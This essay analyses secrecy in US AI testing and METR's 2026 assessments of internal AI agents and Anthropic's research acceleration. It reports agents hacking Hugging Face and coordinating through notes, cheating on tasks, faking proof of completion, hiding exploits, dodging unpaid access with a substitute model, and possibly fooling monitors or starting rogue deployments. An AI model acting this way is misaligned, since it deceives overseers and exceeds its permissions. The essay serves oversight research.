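The framework reportedly leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that this would exempt the Chinese models that worry Washington most. An American company planning to publish a model's weights might also be able to use the model internally for months without review under the framework, even if the model was as capable as a closed one, whose weights the developer keeps private.

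The preference for versions close to release makes sense for judging how dangerous the public product will be, because a model can change considerably after an early test, as Apollo's experience with Claude Opus 4 shows. But it is a disadvantage for assessing internal use. By the time a model is nearly ready for launch, staff may have spent weeks working with earlier versions, which may have behaved worse than the one the government receives.

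In a case from the same summer, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nolan reports that OpenAI researchers traced the breach to early May, when AI agents struggled with security tasks during the evaluation of an unreleased model. The agents began leaving one another notes, which they later used to share partial methods of attack and divide up the work. Because the danger arose while the model was still inside the company, a review of a nearly finished version could easily have come too late.

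The reported limit on employees' access would matter most for internal use. Nolan interprets it as a restriction on the developer's own staff while the government evaluates the model. If that interpretation is correct, the framework would interrupt internal deployment for up to 30 days. It would not restrict internal use in the weeks before the review, and a company could avoid the interruption by not submitting the model.

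But "employees" could also mean government employees. The executive order requires protection against insider risk when the government receives a company's model, and secure storage and access logs are normal ways to provide it. Under this interpretation, the limit would protect OpenAI's or Anthropic's secrets from officials, and the company's own engineers could keep using the model. The text of the framework would presumably show which meaning is correct.

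The government was reviewing models before the framework was ready. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6, and that Google gave it access to 3.5 Flash Cyber before release. In June, the government had also used export controls to force Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 off the market. Companies may consider that when deciding whether to volunteer a model, so the framework may be less voluntary than the order suggests.

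### The freedom-of-information case

Protect Democracy, a US nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. It then sued several federal agencies, as Hale (2026) reported on September 3 in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

The government soon produced 132 pages with nearly everything of interest blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the AI researcher and critic Marcus (2026) wondered whether "mostly blank pages *are* the policy". He found little in the documents except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

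Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, expected the two sides to agree soon on a schedule for releasing more records, and they reached an agreement later in September. But in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

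This office, which Cairncross leads, had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from Britain, and he was due to supervise senior staff from CAISI. A small part of the White House therefore has a say in who tests American models, how the testers work and what the public may read about the testing.

The refusal may not be final. In freedom-of-information cases, a judge can examine withheld documents and order the government to release whatever is not properly exempt. That can take months or years, and AI companies may release several generations of models in the meantime.

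### How much of this needs to be secret

The administration has given little public justification for keeping the whole framework private. The order classifies the cyber tests and the threshold, but not the framework itself. When Axios asked about this, a White House official replied that the lack of classification did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Security is still a reasonable argument for some secrecy. If developers knew exactly which tasks the NSA uses, they could train a model to do badly on them to keep it below the threshold. A foreign government could learn from the tasks which kinds of attack American agencies fear most. Thieves might also learn from detailed results which company's model is worth stealing.

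Confidentiality may also persuade companies to share more. They can refuse to take part, and might if they expected the government to publish embarrassing findings. In his letter, Budd accepted much of the security argument, including the NSA's central role and the danger that adversaries will steal American technology, but he did not think it justified a general halt to CAISI's publications.

Critics object mostly to the secrecy of the rules, which are easier to publish safely than the tests. Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote on X that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger federal rules, argued that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". El-Mallawany calls an arrangement known only to a few powerful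 politicians and companies "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

Smaller developers complain that the largest companies have seen the rules and can plan around them, while competitors have to guess. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups on both the left and the right want the text published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

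These critics disagree about what the rules should be. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that the framework will become a licensing system in practice. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, wants stronger civilian oversight and has co-sponsored a bill to create it. She argues that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Publishing the framework would help both, because neither can yet say precisely what they object to.

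The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety testing, in which the government crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. The comparison is imperfect because a detailed report on a model's hacking skills might help an attacker, a risk that crash-test results don't pose.

However, UK AISI published detailed results on Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills without revealing a usable attack method. CAISI did much the same with Kimi K3. A government tester can evidently report a good deal about what a model can do while keeping the most sensitive details private.

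The framework's definitions of covered models, the length of the review, the rules for choosing partners and any limits on staff use would do little to help a hacker, so the critics are probably right that the framework should be published. The Federation of American Scientists asks NIST to publish one part of it, the criteria for trusted partners. The administration has a better case for keeping the test questions and some of the results secret.

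Tests of internal models are harder to disclose, because even confirming a test could reveal that a model exists. But NIST has published one total that included unreleased models. It could also publish how many of those models the companies intended to keep for internal use, and how many were already in use by staff when testing began. NIST could publish both numbers without identifying a model or a company.

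## METR's 2026 assessment of internal models at four companies

METR has published much more than CAISI about the models companies use internally, although neither names the models. On May 19, 2026, METR released its first Frontier Risk Report, which covers AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, running programs and using other software.

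METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents of February and March plausibly could have started a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. This conclusion is about what the agents could have done, not an event METR discovered.

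### Reviewing a company instead of a model

In late 2025 METR set out a plan to assess each AI company "as an entity" at regular intervals and to combine the results into a public judgement on the whole industry. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 inspired the plan. The pilot began in February 2026.

METR sorted its evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards). Tests of a model at release mostly measure means, and sometimes motive. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Landmark new METR report* (2026), host Rob Wiblin points out that opportunity depends on how secure the company's systems are. The same agent could be fairly harmless at a company that gives it few permissions and dangerous at one that lets it do anything an engineer can do.

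Regular reviews of a company can also cover models that it never releases, but models can come into use between assessments. Wiblin expected METR to repeat the exercise about every six months. If the second assessment had opened on August 16, six months after the first, staff could have been using a model since March 17, 152 days before outside testing began. If METR had then taken as long to publish as it did the first time, the public would have seen the results 244 days after staff began using the model. A company could also adopt and retire a model between assessments, and METR might never see it.

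### From the assessment window to the public report

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including raw chains of thought. The companies also answered questions about the models' abilities, how staff used AI, how the companies monitored that use, and how fast their AI was progressing. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which nonpublic facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

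| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the window opened |
|---|---|---|
| February 16 | METR's assessment window opens | 0 |
| February 24 | Anthropic gives staff an early Claude Mythos Preview | 8 |
| March 16 | The window closes | 28 |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 50 |
| About May 12 | METR sends the companies a draft of the public report | 85 |
| May 19 | METR publishes the report | 92 |

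The report came out 64 days after the window closed. Some delay was hard to avoid because METR had to write four private reports and agree with each company on what it could disclose, and it had no established procedure to follow.

But these models can improve a lot in two months. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 44% in 64 days. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust "in the coming months", and outsiders could not read that warning until two of those months had passed.

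The companies had less control over the industry-wide report than OpenAI had over METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They could withhold their own nonpublic information but had no right to approve the text. METR sent them the draft a week before the planned publication date to notify them, then made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

### What "most capable internal model" rested on

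METR states that each company shared its most capable internal model, but its executive summary does not define that phrase or describe how METR checked the claim. METR probably relied largely on what the companies told it.

The phrase can be interpreted in several ways. One model may be best at programming and another at mathematics or hacking. A company may also have a stronger checkpoint that is still in training, or one that only five researchers use. The wording "model(s)" allowed a company to share several, which would help if different models were best at different tasks, but METR doesn't say how many were shared.

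METR could have caught a crude deception. Its tests would probably have revealed whether a company had shared a model that did worse than its own public one. METR could also compare the model with the company's account of its recent progress and with whatever the company released over the next two months. A company that shared a weak model in March and announced a far stronger one in early April would have had to explain the difference before METR published.

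None of this would expose a company that withheld a stronger model and never released it. There is no evidence that any of the four did so. However, outside assessment matters most when a model is purely internal, which is also when METR would find it hardest to tell whether it had seen the right model.

Readers can't identify the shared models with confidence. METR (2026) puts information about nonpublic models in the most restricted of its six confidentiality levels, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies. The report names some models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, but METR drew on tests of both public and internal models, so companies may not have shared every named model for the pilot.

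Claude Mythos Preview is the most likely candidate for the Anthropic model METR tested. Anthropic's staff received an early version eight days after the window opened, and it was much stronger than Claude Opus 4.6. If Anthropic shared its best model in March, it was probably a version of Mythos Preview. If Anthropic arranged METR's access during the first week and never updated it, METR would have had a different model. 80,000 Hours notes that METR does not say whether it tested Mythos Preview for the report. There is no strong candidate for the models from Google, Meta or OpenAI.

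### The March test of Claude Mythos Preview

METR did test an early version of Mythos Preview in March, whether or not the test was part of the pilot. That test gave a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

Anthropic published the date staff got the model, so this is one of the few cases in which outsiders can estimate how long a model was in use before METR tested it. If METR's access began in March, staff had the model for 5 to 35 days before METR did (T − I). METR would then have had it for 7 to 37 days before Anthropic gave it to partners on April 7. But staff and METR may have had different checkpoints.

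The words "at least" reflect a shortage of hard tasks, which METR faced again with Mythos 5 in June. In late 2025, METR acknowledged that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, and said it was building longer ones. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the version of the measure METR introduced in January, which has more tasks and new testing software. METR already expected to need further changes to keep up with new models, and by March, Mythos Preview was near the limit of what the new version could measure.

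The upper end of the confidence interval is about 6.5 times the lower end, a difference of 2.7 doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is nearly 11 months of progress, so the test could not distinguish a model slightly ahead of the trend from one most of a year ahead. Even the lower end is more than three times METR's central estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max four months earlier.

By November METR had harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a 16-hour time horizon in March would have grown to roughly 80 hours by late November. The 27-hour estimate is probably much lower because the new tasks differ from the old ones and the March estimate was so uncertain, not because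 progress stalled. For the same reasons, the two estimates don't show a reliable trend.

### Means: strong engineers with poor judgement

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR used four of its own benchmarks, two from elsewhere, and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. It also asked the companies what work their agents did.

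The agents did best when they could easily check their progress. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could complete some projects that would take a person weeks. They were similarly strong at finding security flaws and making programs run faster, where a quick test shows whether an attempt has worked.

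They were much worse at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible. It made no money in any of four runs. In an Andon Labs experiment, an AI managing a San Francisco shop ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise.

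This combination largely explains METR's conclusion. To start a small rogue deployment, an agent mainly needs technical skill and permissions that the employee it works for may already have given it. To keep the deployment running, the agent has to hide it from people who may be looking for it, and it can't learn by trial and error because one failed attempt may start an investigation.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly this protection could weaken. Suppose an agent must take 100 steps undetected and has a 2% chance of making a revealing mistake at each one. Its chance of completing all 100 is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If a later model has only a 0.2% chance of a mistake per step, that rises to about 82%. A real company would have many more than 100 opportunities to notice a mistake, and an agent's mistakes would not be independent. But a fairly ordinary improvement in reliability could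 turn a plan that usually fails into one that usually works, so METR was right to put a date on its conclusion.

### Motive: cheating to finish the job

METR collected incidents in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, deceived someone, or both, and rated each for overreach and deceptiveness. The incidents came from published system cards, the companies' private reports, and METR's own tests. In its article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, Secure AI Now, an advocacy group that wants compulsory assessments, counts 44 incidents in METR's report.

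One agent wrote an exploit that would erase itself after running, so that a check of the files would not reveal it. Another made a fake screenshot of a web application and presented it as proof that the work was done. An agent that had accidentally seen the correct answer to a problem widened the margin of error in its own answer, because a very precise answer might look suspicious.

Agents often cheated on hard tasks. Secure AI Now reports cheating in 16% of apparently successful runs on METR's hardest evaluation tasks. According to 80,000 Hours, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of runs on one programming task that METR had made especially difficult. The two figures are compatible because the first covers only apparently successful runs across many tasks, while the second covers all runs on a single task. Neither is an estimate of how often agents cheat in ordinary work, most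 of which is easier.

METR gave little weight to benchmarks that put a model in a staged situation to see whether it misbehaves. The main problem with such tests is that a model may recognize them. Claude Opus 4.6's outputs repeatedly mentioned that it might be in a test when Apollo Research evaluated it that January. Cheating on a real task is better evidence in this respect, because the agent is working toward a good result on a task that nobody designed to elicit misbehavior. METR also considered how the companies trained their models. If training rewards an agent for appearing to finish a task, it will sometimes reward successful cheating.

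Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The motive for a rogue deployment would therefore probably be mundane. In Wiblin's example, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that turned out to have no credit. Claude noticed that the scoring program checked only the output, found a free AI model online and used that instead. An agent that runs short of computing power on a large project might similarly take some of the company's without permission.

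Both secondary accounts go somewhat further than METR. 80,000 Hours introduces the finding as being about models pursuing "their own independent goals" and omits the word "plausibly". But most of METR's evidence concerns agents that broke rules to complete tasks they had been assigned. That is still dangerous, since taking computing power for a mundane reason is just as unauthorised, but it is quite different from a model secretly working towards a long-term aim.

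The absence of worse incidents is also only moderately reassuring, because METR could usually learn about events inside a company only if the company had noticed them and chosen to report them. METR's own tests do not have this problem, but they cover a tiny part of what the agents do.

### Opportunity: permissions, monitoring and readable reasoning

The companies' answers suggest that agents had many chances to misbehave. Secure AI Now quotes Anthropic as saying that AI wrote "a large percentage" of its code, Google as saying that staff used AI in "almost all work that involves writing code", and OpenAI as describing AI as part of its daily research. Agents often had permissions similar to an employee's. METR knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of agents.

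Some important resources had better protection. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to a model's weights. An agent with one engineer's permissions would therefore need to persuade another person before copying itself out of the company.

Several companies also had automated monitors watching the agents. METR found that the monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring found weaknesses, but concluded that current models would have great difficulty exploiting them.

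METR was more optimistic about monitors that read an agent's reasoning, provided that the agent has to reason in writing. Several kinds of evidence suggested that this was true of the best models. Information about the models' architecture indicated that none of the four companies' most capable models could carry out a long chain of reasoning, in which each step depends on the last, without writing it out. METR also measured how models performed on four benchmarks without written reasoning, and ran experiments on how misleading the reasoning could be.

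METR's earlier experiments show why this matters. It asked models to solve a difficult problem in one science while convincing a monitor that they were working in another. Monitors that could read the reasoning were highly effective, largely because the model nearly always wrote down its plan to deceive them. But METR also reported that a small model could learn to fool a monitor if its training directly rewarded doing so.

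METR needed to know how the companies had trained their models to reason. The companies said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. If that is true, a plan in the reasoning that looks harmless is more likely to be harmless. METR could test the models, but it would have had great difficulty verifying the companies' statement about training. A company could also train reasoning to look better without intending to.

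### Silent exit and missing claims

In a footnote to the summary, METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot "to provide robust accountability". Any company could withdraw for any reason before it approved the use of its nonpublic information. If one had, METR would not have told the public that the company had taken part.

This could make the industry look safer than it is. Suppose a share *w* of companies have a serious problem, a share *q* of those withdraw, and no other company does. Among the companies left in the report, the share with a serious problem is then:

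*w*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *wq*)

If 30% of companies have a serious problem and half of those withdraw, only about 18% of the remaining companies have one. Readers can't correct for this because they don't know how many companies started. A company might also withdraw because it lacks staff time or worries about trade secrets, so a withdrawal would not necessarily mean that METR had found something bad.

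METR's home page lists Amazon alongside the four companies as a past partner in pilot "frontier risk assessments", but doesn't explain what Amazon did. Amazon probably didn't join this assessment and then withdraw, because METR promised not to disclose withdrawals and is unlikely to have broken that promise on its own home page. Amazon may have joined a different pilot.

Companies that stayed could redact or anonymise any nonpublic information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies also removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not flag these individually.

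METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, partly because it needs good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. An evaluator has some reason to omit such claims even without that need. But if METR demanded stronger evidence for unflattering claims than for flattering ones, the report would be too favorable to the companies even if every sentence were true.

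A reader who commented under the summary argued that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation. The argument has some merit, because METR relies on the companies for access to their internal models, which donors can't provide. METR doesn't need the companies' money. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

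### Why METR stands by its conclusions

METR stands by the report despite these compromises. No company could approve or block the industry-wide publication. METR considered none of the redacted information important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also had more direct access to nonpublic information than in earlier evaluations. METR later wrote that this access allowed it to put a limit on the risk without the caveats its previous projects needed.

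The compromises affect the two halves of the conclusion differently. Silent exits, redactions and friendly editing would all tend to hide bad news, so they probably don't weaken METR's finding that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. If the companies withheld anything important, the situation is likely worse than METR reported.

The reassuring half of the conclusion, that the agents could not make such a deployment highly robust, is more open to doubt. It would be wrong if a company had withheld a much stronger model, or if METR had failed to draw out the agents' full abilities. It also applies only to four companies. Still, the agents' failures at strategy and stealth were large and appeared in several kinds of test, including tests of public models that others can repeat. A hidden model would have to be considerably better to overturn the conclusion for March.

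Outsiders can only partly check the report. Ajeya Cotra, who led the project with fellow METR researcher Hjalmar Wijk, argued that September that assessors should publish as much of their evidence as possible (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra 2026, written in a personal capacity). Readers would then have to trust that the assessors were not lying, but they could judge the difficult scientific questions for themselves.

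Cotra thinks this would also expose assessors who are incompetent or too friendly to the companies they assess, and help AI companies learn from one another, since social and legal obstacles make it hard for them to share details privately. She considers all this more urgent than verifying companies' safety claims, which she finds too vague to prove or disprove.

The Frontier Risk Report partly meets this standard. METR describes its tests and many of the incidents, and it is unusually open about its compromises. But an outside scientist can't repeat a test on an unnamed internal model or inspect the facts a company removed. Cotra accepts that protecting trade secrets makes complete transparency impossible.

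### The round planned for late 2026

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, and 80,000 Hours expected it to begin within a few months of the May report. As of December 5, METR had not announced a second round covering several companies. METR lists only two risk assessment exercises, the February–March pilot and one from August to October. The second, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers only Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

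A second round could be under way without the public knowing. METR keeps its testing dates secret, and the first round took 92 days from the opening of the window to publication. If a second round opened on November 1 and took as long, its report would come out on February 1, 2027. METR may also have postponed the round, or some companies may have declined to take part.

METR may also have changed its approach. It now recommends separate investigations of a developer's internal incidents, of whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and of how much AI is speeding up its research. In October, METR published the results of three weeks of testing OpenAI's internal monitoring, done by one of METR's employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Such work can examine one company in more depth, but it does not show how the industry as a whole is doing.

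METR has listed no later assessment of internal agents at Google or Meta, so its public findings on those companies still describe February and March. If the time horizons of the companies' agents have doubled every 3.6 to four months, as METR has measured elsewhere, they grew by a factor of roughly 4.5 to 5.3 between March 16 and December 5.

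## METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

For its second risk assessment exercise of 2026, a small METR team worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 to find out how much AI was speeding up the development of new models. METR already knew a good deal about Anthropic's internal work from reviewing three of the company's risk reports since the previous October.

### Three reviews of Anthropic's own case

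In a risk report, a company explains why it thinks the danger from its models is acceptable. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 covered nine ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe. They included poisoning the training data of future models, planting hidden flaws in code and running copies of itself inside the company without permission.

Anthropic gave three general reasons for thinking the risk was very low. The model was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, it could not reliably cover its tracks on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

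For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, raw samples from its alignment tests and a draft review by its Alignment Stress-Testing Team. METR interviewed key employees and asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions. METR also asked how Anthropic had checked its monitors' accuracy, how far training might have made the model's written reasoning less trustworthy, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

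METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low but disagreed with some of the reasoning. For example, Anthropic argued that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since staff would then give it fewer opportunities to do harm. METR replied that such a model might still do so to mislead researchers about long-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity.

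Anthropic revised its report during the review. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor. The revisions probably improved the report, but readers could not see how strong Anthropic's case had been before METR helped correct it. In 2026 METR began publishing separate reviews of the original and revised reports, and it recommends that readers use the review of the original.

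METR did this in March for Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Its main concern was that Anthropic's alignment tests might have missed problems because the model recognised that it was being tested. METR noted some minor misbehaviour that those tests had not caught, and suspected there might be more. Besides documents, METR (2026) used its own measurement of the model's time horizon and preliminary results from several unreleased tests.

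A reviewer who reads a company's case can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, which no test of the model can show. But a reviewer who only reads depends on what the company noticed and wrote down. A tester can find behaviour that the company missed, and can disprove a claim about the model even if everyone at the company believes it. Neither method replaces the other, particularly for a model that only staff use.

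### The May verdict on automated research

The third review concerned a different danger, that AI might take over research and development. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Much of the evidence was not public. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied on internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of 16 employees about their use of the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.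 Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Fifteen people answered that question, with one answer missing. Even a unanimous result would be fairly weak evidence. If 18% of all staff disagreed with the majority, a random sample of 15 would contain no dissenters about 5% of the time.

METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had concentrated on full automation. AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it, and that might be dangerous too. METR went on to investigate this possibility in August.

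METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. In March, METR had similarly written that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

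In both reviews, METR relied partly on what happened after the model's release. A model that stays inside the company has no outside users to discover its abilities or complain about its behaviour. METR would have only the company's case and its own tests. In May, it found the company's case inadequate.

### What Anthropic gave METR

The August assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over eleven weeks, that is roughly 28 person-weeks of work. METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. Anthropic also supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

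In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR calling its access to data on Anthropic's research "unprecedented". (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The data included measurements from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and from reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results on tasks. METR also saw benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and the amount of computing power Anthropic used for each kind of training.

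*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR got more than it had expected, even though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information from the published text.

METR's approach to such arrangements, which it had set out on October 14, allowed it to tell readers whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on redacted information. This is a clear improvement on the four-company pilot, in which a company could withdraw silently.

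These terms were also better than those of another METR review that autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report of August 2026 and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and did not change its conclusions.

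But if Anthropic had vetoed the review, the public might never have learned that it existed. Readers who see only published reviews can't tell how often companies use such a veto. If a company redacts a review instead, and the reviewer is free to disclose the redactions, readers can at least learn that something is missing. Jurkovic and colleagues expected later work to have different terms.

### Whether METR used the unreleased models

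Accounts of METR's access to the models themselves differ. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that METR lacked "unrestricted" access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, which could mean it had some access. Brinsa writes that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models.

METR's description supports Brinsa. It lists data, analyses, forecasts and interviews, and the only item about the internal models themselves is their benchmark scores. So in this project METR assessed the unreleased models through Anthropic's records, without running them.

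Some of the confusion probably comes from an announcement Anthropic made two weeks before the assessment ended. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated October 15, said the company had started to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic said only that it had "started" to provide this access, but a reader could easily assume that METR had it for all eleven weeks.

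METR also used one of the unreleased models that autumn, in its separate pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not try that model in this assessment.

Not running the models was probably reasonable. METR wanted to know how fast Anthropic's models had improved over more than two years, and a few more tests of the newest one would have added little. However, METR could not check Anthropic's internal scores by repeating the benchmarks. Its separate test of Mythos 5.2 provides a small independent check.

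### Models 2, 3 and 4

METR's assessment calls the unreleased models Model 2 through Model 4. Anthropic first disclosed Model 2, which it described as more capable than Claude Mythos 5, when it published its 186-page risk report on August 14, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

The lead was fairly small. Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Before the speedup of early 2026, Anthropic's models had gained about eight points in six months. At that pace, 1.5 points is about five weeks of progress, and at twice that pace it is about two and a half weeks.

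The risk report covered Anthropic's models as of July 15, so Model 2 had probably existed for at least 30 days before the company disclosed it. More is known about Model 3's history, because the version METR calls "Model 3 Early" was a snapshot of Mythos 5.2. The table compares what was happening inside Anthropic with what a list of launches would show.

| Date in 2026 | Inside Anthropic | Latest Mythos model launched |
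|---|---|---|
| July 15 | Cut-off date of the risk report that covers Model 2 | Mythos 5 |
| August 14 | Anthropic discloses Model 2 | Mythos 5 |
| September 23 | METR has already tested an early Model 3 | Mythos 5.1 |
| November 5 | METR publishes its assessment, which covers Models 2, 3 and 4 | Mythos 5.1 |
| November 9 | Anthropic launches Model 3 as Mythos 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |

Anyone who followed only launches would have missed Model 2 in July and Model 3 in September, and might also have misjudged the trend. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone were compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate. The internal models' scores continue along the steeper line, which makes that explanation much harder to believe.

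Anthropic had earlier estimated, in a system card for Claude Haiku, one of its smaller models, that progress had sped up to about 1.7 times the old rate. Mowshowitz reports that adding the more recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. The increase is modest compared with the uncertainty in either figure, so the internal models are better evidence that the speedup lasted than of its exact size.

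### Why the date of first staff access matters

To measure how fast models improve, METR needs a date for each score. The launch date is the easiest to find, but a company may hold one model back for a week and another for two months. Brinsa considers the date when most Anthropic employees got access to a model one of the most useful in the assessment. A model that never goes on sale has no launch date, but the employee access date puts it on the same timeline as the others.

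A formula shows how launch dates can mislead. Suppose the scores of two models differ by *S* points and staff get them *t* days apart. The company launches the older model *d*₁ days after staff get it, and the newer one *d*₂ days after. The true rate of progress is *S*/*t*, but someone who uses launch dates will calculate:

*S* / (*t* + *d*₂ − *d*₁)

Launch dates give the right rate of progress if the delay between staff getting a model and its launch stays constant, but they make progress look slower than it is if the delay grows. Suppose a newer model scores 8 points higher than the previous one, and staff get the two models 60 days apart. The true rate is 4 points every 30 days. If the delay rises from 10 days to 42, which is how long Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before its announcement, the launches are 92 days apart and the calculated rate is 2.6 points every 30 days, about a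 third too low.

A company may well hold back its strongest models longer, for safety reasons or because a government asks it to. Launch dates would then be least reliable when the models were becoming most dangerous. A company could also rush a launch to beat a competitor, which would make progress look faster than it was.

The date when staff get a model also matters because a model can speed up research only after researchers start using it. If Anthropic's progress had accelerated in October and staff had received a much better model in December, that model could not have caused the acceleration. Without the internal date, an outsider might credit the speedup to the wrong model, or to AI when something else caused it.

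The day most staff get a model can be later than the start of internal use, because a small group may have worked with it before. Staff may also first receive an early checkpoint that is considerably weaker than the one Anthropic later scores. If METR paired the later checkpoint's score with the date staff received the earlier one, it would overestimate the speed of progress.

### About twice the earlier rate

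Most of the METR team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

The main public evidence is the growth of scores on Anthropic's capability index. METR used several methods to compare growth since October 2025 with earlier growth.

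| Method | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including nonpublic evidence | About 2 times |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. But the confidence interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale, which both matter a great deal. Measuring how much better one model is than another requires an assumption about how difficulty is distributed across benchmarks. The result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on that assumption, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

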